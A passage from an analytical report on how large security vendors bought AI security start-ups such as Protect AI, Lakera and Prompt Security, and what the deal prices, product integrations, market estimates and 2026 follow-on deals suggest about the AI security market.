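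The shortfall for Prompt Security is between $70 million and $120 million. Since SentinelOne's $180 million already includes both cash and shares, the most likely explanation is awards to employees who stay. SentinelOne used such terms when it agreed to buy another company, Observo, three days after completing the Prompt Security deal. Nearly half of the shares in the Observo deal were subject to vesting, meaning recipients get them only once they meet certain conditions. But the notice includes no mention of vesting for Prompt Security.

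Palo Alto's accounts also allow a rough test of the estimates for Robust Intelligence. In the four start-up purchases they cover in enough detail, including Protect AI, 11% to 20% of the total went to employees for future work. At 20%, Cisco's recorded price of $225 million would correspond to a total of about $280 million. A total of $400 million would require 44%. Cisco may have given employees an unusually large share, since it was buying scarce AI researchers, and Palo Alto's figures leave out any cash retention bonuses. Even so, the estimates of $400 million to $500 million are probably too high.

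These differences matter for the total. The research firm Forrester's estimates for the five deals add up to $1.88 billion. Replacing $300 million with $190 million for Lakera, and $250 million with $180 million for Prompt Security, gives

$1.88 billion − $0.11 billion − $0.07 billion = $1.70 billion.

This sum still includes an outside estimate for Robust Intelligence, apparently $500 million. Using only the buyers' figures, with $225 million as the upper limit for Robust Intelligence, gives

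$225 million + $634.5 million + $180 million + $180 million + $190 million = $1,409.5 million.

The recorded prices therefore come to at most about $1.41 billion, a quarter less than Forrester's total. The buyers' full cost was higher because this sum excludes payments for future work, which came to $79.4 million for Protect AI alone.

### The products after the sales

By April 2025, only seven months after completing the purchase, Cisco had launched AI Defense, which tests and protects customers' AI systems, and was connecting it to ServiceNow's software for managing security work. Cisco (2025) also announced controls to stop malicious model files before they enter a company's network, block models with restrictive licences and flag models from suppliers the customer has banned. Robust Intelligence had no network equipment of its own to enforce such a ban. The new controls are the clearest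 example of Cisco doing what it bought the company to do, although the announcement is not evidence of how well they work.

Some of the people who joined Cisco from Robust Intelligence formed a team called Foundation AI. Its first release was a free language model designed to help security staff do their jobs, whereas Robust Intelligence had sold products to protect AI systems. Cisco therefore paid partly for general AI expertise, and AI Defense's sales alone would be an incomplete measure of whether the acquisition was worth the price.

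Palo Alto Networks put Protect AI's products into its Prisma AIRS platform. When the deal closed, it named two users of the platform, the government contractor Leidos and the technology company TELUS Digital. Leidos had been an early customer of Protect AI and was a partner of both companies, so the merger didn't win it as a new customer. TELUS Digital was an early customer of Prisma AIRS, and it praised features that track how AI tools call other software. Neither case shows that the merger had increased sales. The merger was very recent, and the two companies still planned separate booths at a security conference that August.

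Palo Alto's accounts for that fiscal year cannot settle the matter, because the year ended nine days after the purchase. Eight days after completing the purchase, Palo Alto agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, which controls who and what can log in to a company's systems. It presented that deal, too, as a way to secure AI agents. Protect AI cost about a fortieth as much, so its products were likely to become one part of a much larger plan.

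SentinelOne's early results don't show the effect of buying Prompt Security either. CTech reported the purchase alongside a 22% rise in quarterly revenue, to $242.2 million, but that quarter ended on 31 July, before SentinelOne owned the company.

Check Point completed the Lakera deal late in 2025 and reported that security subscription revenue grew 11% in the fourth quarter, to $325 million. It did not say how much of this came from Lakera, which probably contributed little because it joined partway through the quarter. In February 2026 Check Point bought Cyata, whose software finds the AI agents on a customer's computers and in its online services and checks how they are set up. Lakera Guard could screen an agent's conversations but could not identify which agents a customer had, so the Lakera deal had evidently left a gap in Check Point's range.

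The most recent evidence is Bishop (2026), *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade*, which reported that F5 planned to double its number of sales specialists for AI security products and more than double its marketing of them. A year after buying CalypsoAI, F5 evidently still thought AI security was worth a bigger investment. It also seems to have found that its existing sales staff were not enough, which weakens the common argument that an incumbent can sell a start-up's product through its own sales force at little extra cost.

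F5's shares fell about 20% on 28 October 2026, after the company forecast slower revenue growth and lower profit margins for the coming year. The forecast covered the whole company, and $180 million is a small purchase for F5, so the CalypsoAI acquisition does not explain the fall. Under its plan, however, F5 is spending more on AI security before the returns are clear.

### Founders, staff and free tools

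Ian Swanson, a founder of Protect AI and its chief executive, joined Palo Alto as vice president of product for Prisma AIRS, the platform that absorbed his company. Documents from the time of the sales cannot show whether he and the other start-ups' founders were still in their jobs in late 2026. Even if they were, this would be weak evidence that the mergers had worked, because employees still owed part of their payment have a strong reason to stay until they receive it, however the product is doing. Many founders also leave soon after being paid, even when a merger has gone well.

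Many people who never paid these start-ups use their free tools. Researchers were still testing Protect AI's ModelScan and LLM Guard in 2026, so both remained available after the sale, but Palo Alto may have stopped updating them. A scanner that is no longer updated will still run for years, but it will miss newer attacks.

The buyers are already well known, so they also have less reason to maintain free tools than the start-ups had. Palo Alto had more than 70,000 customers when it bought Protect AI. But free tools cost little to maintain compared with a $634.5 million purchase, and abandoning them would annoy the developers Palo Alto hopes to win over. Users can better judge whether a tool will catch new attacks by when its detection rules were last updated than by recent changes to its documentation.

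## What the acquisitions say about the AI security market

Established companies bought five of the six start-ups in just over a year. There are three plausible explanations. AI security may be becoming a feature of larger security platforms, much as spam filtering became part of email services. It may be a lasting market of its own, which the buyers wanted to enter. Or the buyers may have acted before anyone knew how much customers would pay, in order to hire scarce specialists and have a product to offer. The explanations overlap, but they have different implications for whether independent vendors such as HiddenLayer can last and whether customers will keep paying for AI security separately.

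### AI security as a feature of larger platforms

Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* (2025) lists eight large vendors that had spent more than $2 billion on AI security start-ups in 18 months. The list includes the buyers of Robust Intelligence and its rivals, as well as CrowdStrike (which bought Pangea for $260 million), Cato Networks (Aim Security, for $300 million to $350 million) and Tenable (Apex Security, for about $105 million). Most of these buyers planned to add the start-up's technology to their existing products. Tenable, for instance, wanted its risk-management platform to cover AI systems too.

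Forrester says companies bought AI security start-ups because existing security tools could not deal with threats such as prompt injection, and buying a solution was faster than building one. The start-ups had working products, researchers with doctorates and some early Fortune 500 customers. Even with customers, they had reasons to sell to a large company. Security budgets were tight, and governments increasingly wanted suppliers to build and staff their products locally, which a small company cannot do in every country.

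Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, went further in an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026). Care had earlier helped define the market for fraud detection, where vendors at first sold separate tools for jobs such as recognising a customer's device, and no department owned the budget. It became a proper market when buyers wanted one system to combine the signals from these tools and decide, at the moment of payment, whether to allow it.

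Care thinks AI security is at the same early stage. He expects model scanning and most posture management to become features of cloud security platforms, data security platforms or developer tools, and prompt-injection detection to move into gateways and model developers' own guardrails. He expects the lasting product to be one that decides, while an agent is running, what the agent may do and on whose behalf.

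His forecast is most convincing for model scanning. Hugging Face already scans every public repository, so a company gets some scanning without buying a scanner. The forecast about agents is less certain, because current detectors are poor at judging whether an agent's actions fit its purpose. The comparison with fraud also has a weakness. When a bank lets a fraudulent payment through, the customer often complains, and the bank can use the case to improve its system. A company may never find out that a hijacked agent emailed a contract to a stranger.

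Even if Care is right, customers might still pay for these features. A platform vendor can charge extra for model scanning, so demand for scanning could persist even if separate scanning companies disappeared.

### HiddenLayer and the case for a separate market

HiddenLayer is the best example of a company that stayed independent and grew. In September 2026, it raised $100 million from Delta-v Capital and other investors, including Morgan Stanley and Microsoft's venture fund M12. The round brought its total funding to more than $155 million, according to Arghire in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

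HiddenLayer reports its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, grew more than tenfold over the year. It signed more than 50 new customers, including banks, insurers, airlines, drug companies and US defence and intelligence agencies. It also says it helps a leading developer of AI models protect more than 700 million weekly users.

These are the company's own figures, and it has not published its starting revenue, which was probably small. If HiddenLayer had started at $10 million, it would now have revenue of more than $100 million a year, about a fifth of the $508 million that the research firm Gartner (2026) expects all customers to spend on AI application security in 2026. If 50 new customers accounted for all the growth, each would have to pay nearly $2 million a year. A starting figure of a few million dollars is more plausible. Tenfold growth from there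 is still impressive, but one or two large contracts could account for much of it.

HiddenLayer has also moved from predictive models towards agents, and is spending the new money on them. Its agent monitoring resembles the product Care expects to last. The company's growth is therefore good evidence of demand for protecting agents, but weaker evidence that the scanners and prompt filters of 2022 to 2024 could have supported independent companies.

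Gartner estimates the whole market at $2.84 billion in 2026, up 83% in a year, and forecasts $4.78 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Two of its segments match the six companies' products fairly well. AI application security makes up $508 million of the 2026 total, and AI usage control, which covers products like Prompt Security's browser extension, makes up $433 million. Nearly half of the 2026 total, $1.37 billion, is in a category called "other", so the total is a poor guide to what these vendors could earn.

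These estimates are also easy to confuse. In May, Gartner (2026) put spending on "AI cybersecurity" at $51.3 billion for the same year, 18 times as much, presumably because that category includes security products that use AI. According to Software Strategies Blog, MarketsandMarkets' 2026 figure for securing AI matches Gartner's but covers different things, including services. The match therefore doesn't confirm either estimate.

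Even a growing market would not guarantee HiddenLayer's independence, since Gartner counts all customer spending, regardless of which vendors receive it. Gartner expects established vendors to keep their lead in AI gateways and governance software. It sees a wave of start-ups in application security and usage control, and expects larger security companies to buy them.

### Buying before demand was proven

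Forrester's account also supports the third explanation. Forrester says that, above all, the buyers did not want to be the only large vendor without an AI security product. A company with that motive will buy even if few customers are asking for such a product, because the loss from being left out could be much larger than the price.

The prices were high compared with what customers were spending. Gartner's growth rates imply the following spending in 2025:

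$508 million / 1.821 ≈ $279 million for AI application security

$433 million / 1.866 ≈ $232 million for AI usage control

Together that is about $511 million in spending across all customers and vendors. The recorded prices of the five start-ups came to as much as $1.41 billion, 2.8 times that amount, although the five had only part of the market. The buyers were paying for future growth. This is common in technology acquisitions and may prove sensible here, since spending is growing by more than 80% a year.

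It is harder to tell how much of the money was for staff. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco both seem to have paid partly for expertise, but a team alone can cost much less. Check Point bought the team and technology of Deepchecks, a start-up that evaluates AI systems, for a reported $10 million to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Check Point had paid roughly ten to twenty times as much for Lakera. Unless Lakera's staff were far more numerous or sought after than Deepchecks's, Check Point was also paying for Lakera's product and customers.

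Four kinds of evidence would help distinguish a useful feature from a purchase made mainly out of caution. The most informative is separate pricing. If customers pay extra for AI security when they could leave it out, they want it, but if the vendor bundles it, a large number of "users" may only mean that the bundle is popular. In 2025, Forrester advised customers to ask their vendors whether AI security would be priced separately or bundled.

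Renewals matter because a company may buy its first AI security product from a budget for experiments and drop it a year later. Product revenue would also be useful, but a vendor that sells a bundle can largely decide how much of the price to credit to each part. Staff retention is informative mainly after the last deferred payments. If the specialists leave then and the product keeps improving and selling, the buyer acquired more than their skills.

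Usage alone is a poor measure of demand when a tool is free. Promptfoo, a start-up founded in 2024, makes open-source software that attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* reports that by March 2026 teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, or over 125, used it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that just over 30 were running its enterprise platform in July 2025. Growth over those eight months may explain some of the difference, but many large companies evidently used the tool without buying the platform.

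### What buyers wanted in 2026

Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and CrowdStrike had each bought an AI security start-up by the end of 2025, and each bought or agreed to buy at least one more in 2026. This suggests that the purchases of 2024 and 2025 were not a one-off precaution. The table lists some of the main 2026 deals, with details from SecurityWeek's roundup and four other reports: Kovacs, *Check Point Announces Trio of Acquisitions Amid Solid 2025 Earnings Beat*; OpenAI (2026); Palmer (2026), *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*; and Otto (2026), *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*.

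| Announced | Buyer and start-up | Price | What the start-up's product does |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Check Point, Cyata | About $65 million together with another start-up, Rotate (reported) | Finds and controls agents |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, Promptfoo | Not disclosed | Tests AI applications by attacking them |
| May 2026 | Cisco, Astrix | $400 million (estimate) | Manages agents' accounts and permissions |
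| May 2026 | Akamai, LayerX | $205 million | Controls employees' AI use in the browser |
| July 2026 | Cyera, Oasis | $1 billion | Manages agents' accounts and permissions |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike, Fiddler AI | $400 million (reported) | Monitors agents and traces their decisions |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike, Dreadnode | $95 million (reported) | Tests models and agents by attacking them |

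The largest sums went to companies that deal with agents. Astrix and Oasis manage non-human identities, the accounts and access keys that software uses to log in to other systems. An agent with narrow permissions can do only limited damage, even if a prompt injection gets past every filter. Limiting permissions also avoids much of the false-alarm problem, because it enforces a rule about access and doesn't depend on judging whether text is hostile.

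CrowdStrike's two purchases show that one buyer can treat AI security as both a product and a feature. Fiddler's software will become a named product, Falcon Observe, which records how an agent reached a decision, so that a company can explain it to an auditor, and filters prompts and outputs. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 kinds of attack against models and agents. CrowdStrike plans to build it into an existing product, Falcon Guardian, which will use the results to recommend fixes, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). Fiddler's price was about four times Dreadnode's, which is consistent with Care's view that controlling agents in use is worth more than a separate testing tool, but the prices are only weak evidence because the companies may also differ in size and sales.

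Some deals that the trade press lists under AI security involve products that use AI for security work rather than protect AI. Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes Palo Alto's September purchase of Console as an AI security acquisition, after those of Koi and Portkey earlier in the year. But Palo Alto will use Console to help customers automate their responses to security problems, so the deal has little bearing on demand for protecting AI.

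Vendors have bought repeatedly, which rules out a one-off precaution, but they could also have been afraid of missing out, first on language models and then on agents. In May 2026 Cyera bought Genie Security, a start-up that tries to keep company data out of AI tools, for an estimated $50 million. Genie was five months old, so it is unlikely to have had many customer renewals.

New funding is similarly ambiguous evidence of customer demand. Alice, which sells model defences and guardrails, raised $140 million, so HiddenLayer's round was not unique. Funding for all security start-ups rose about 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, although the number of deals fell at every stage. The third quarter still had 62 early rounds, which raised $1.16 billion in total. Care says that investors favour AI because they believe that is where they can sell their stakes at a profit. If so, start-ups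 raise money partly because large vendors are buying, and the funding is not independent proof that customers want the products.

### What customers gain and lose

A company that already uses Palo Alto's or Cisco's security products can now add AI security under an existing contract, from a supplier it has already vetted. This matters most to companies without AI security specialists, which might otherwise have bought nothing. Forrester warned that combining the products would take time, though it expected less trouble than usual because the startups were small and had few products. The main danger is that customers accept whatever guardrail comes with the platform without testing it on their own traffic.

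The acquisitions changed less than it might seem, though the loss of independent testers is a real concern. All six start-ups already sold both tests and guardrails, so each had an interest in tests that made its own guardrail look good. The most useful comparisons have come from outside researchers, such as Palit and Woods, who do not need the vendors to be independent but do need access to their products. Some vendors did not offer that access, and customers could press their suppliers to allow such tests. New testing companies may also appear. In September 2026, *Akto named pioneer in Gartner's AI security quadrant* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on Gartner's first comparison of start-ups in AI application security.

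Dependence on one supplier is harder to avoid because the large vendors are merging. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy its rival Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares (Jones, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion amid turbulent threat environment*). Customers would no longer be able to bargain by threatening to move from one to the other.

Buying from a start-up also has risks. In October Anthropic took on the team of Opaque Systems, whose technology lets AI systems use confidential data while hardware protects it. Opaque is now winding down, according to *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026), and its customers may have to replace a product that still worked. Whichever kind of supplier a company chooses, it can make switching easier later by keeping its own test prompts and records of past attacks in a form that other tools can read.

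OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different problem. Companies use Promptfoo to test models from many developers, and The Next Web notes that its users include teams at Anthropic and Google. OpenAI now owns a tool that can make its own models look better or worse than its rivals'. Without falsifying anything, it could favor its own models by being slow to add attacks that work especially well on them, or slow to support a competitor's new model.

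Promptfoo's founders have promised to keep the software open source and continue supporting other developers' models. Because the code is public, outsiders can check how it scores an answer, and users can run the tests on their own computers. OpenAI also has a reason to maintain the tool, because in June 2026 it announced that it was closing its own testing product, Evals, and told customers to move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026).

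These are good answers to the fear of rigged scores, but they are less reassuring about missing attacks, because public code doesn't show which attacks a tool's developers decided to leave for later. A company choosing between OpenAI's models and a competitor's should therefore run at least some tests that neither developer controls.
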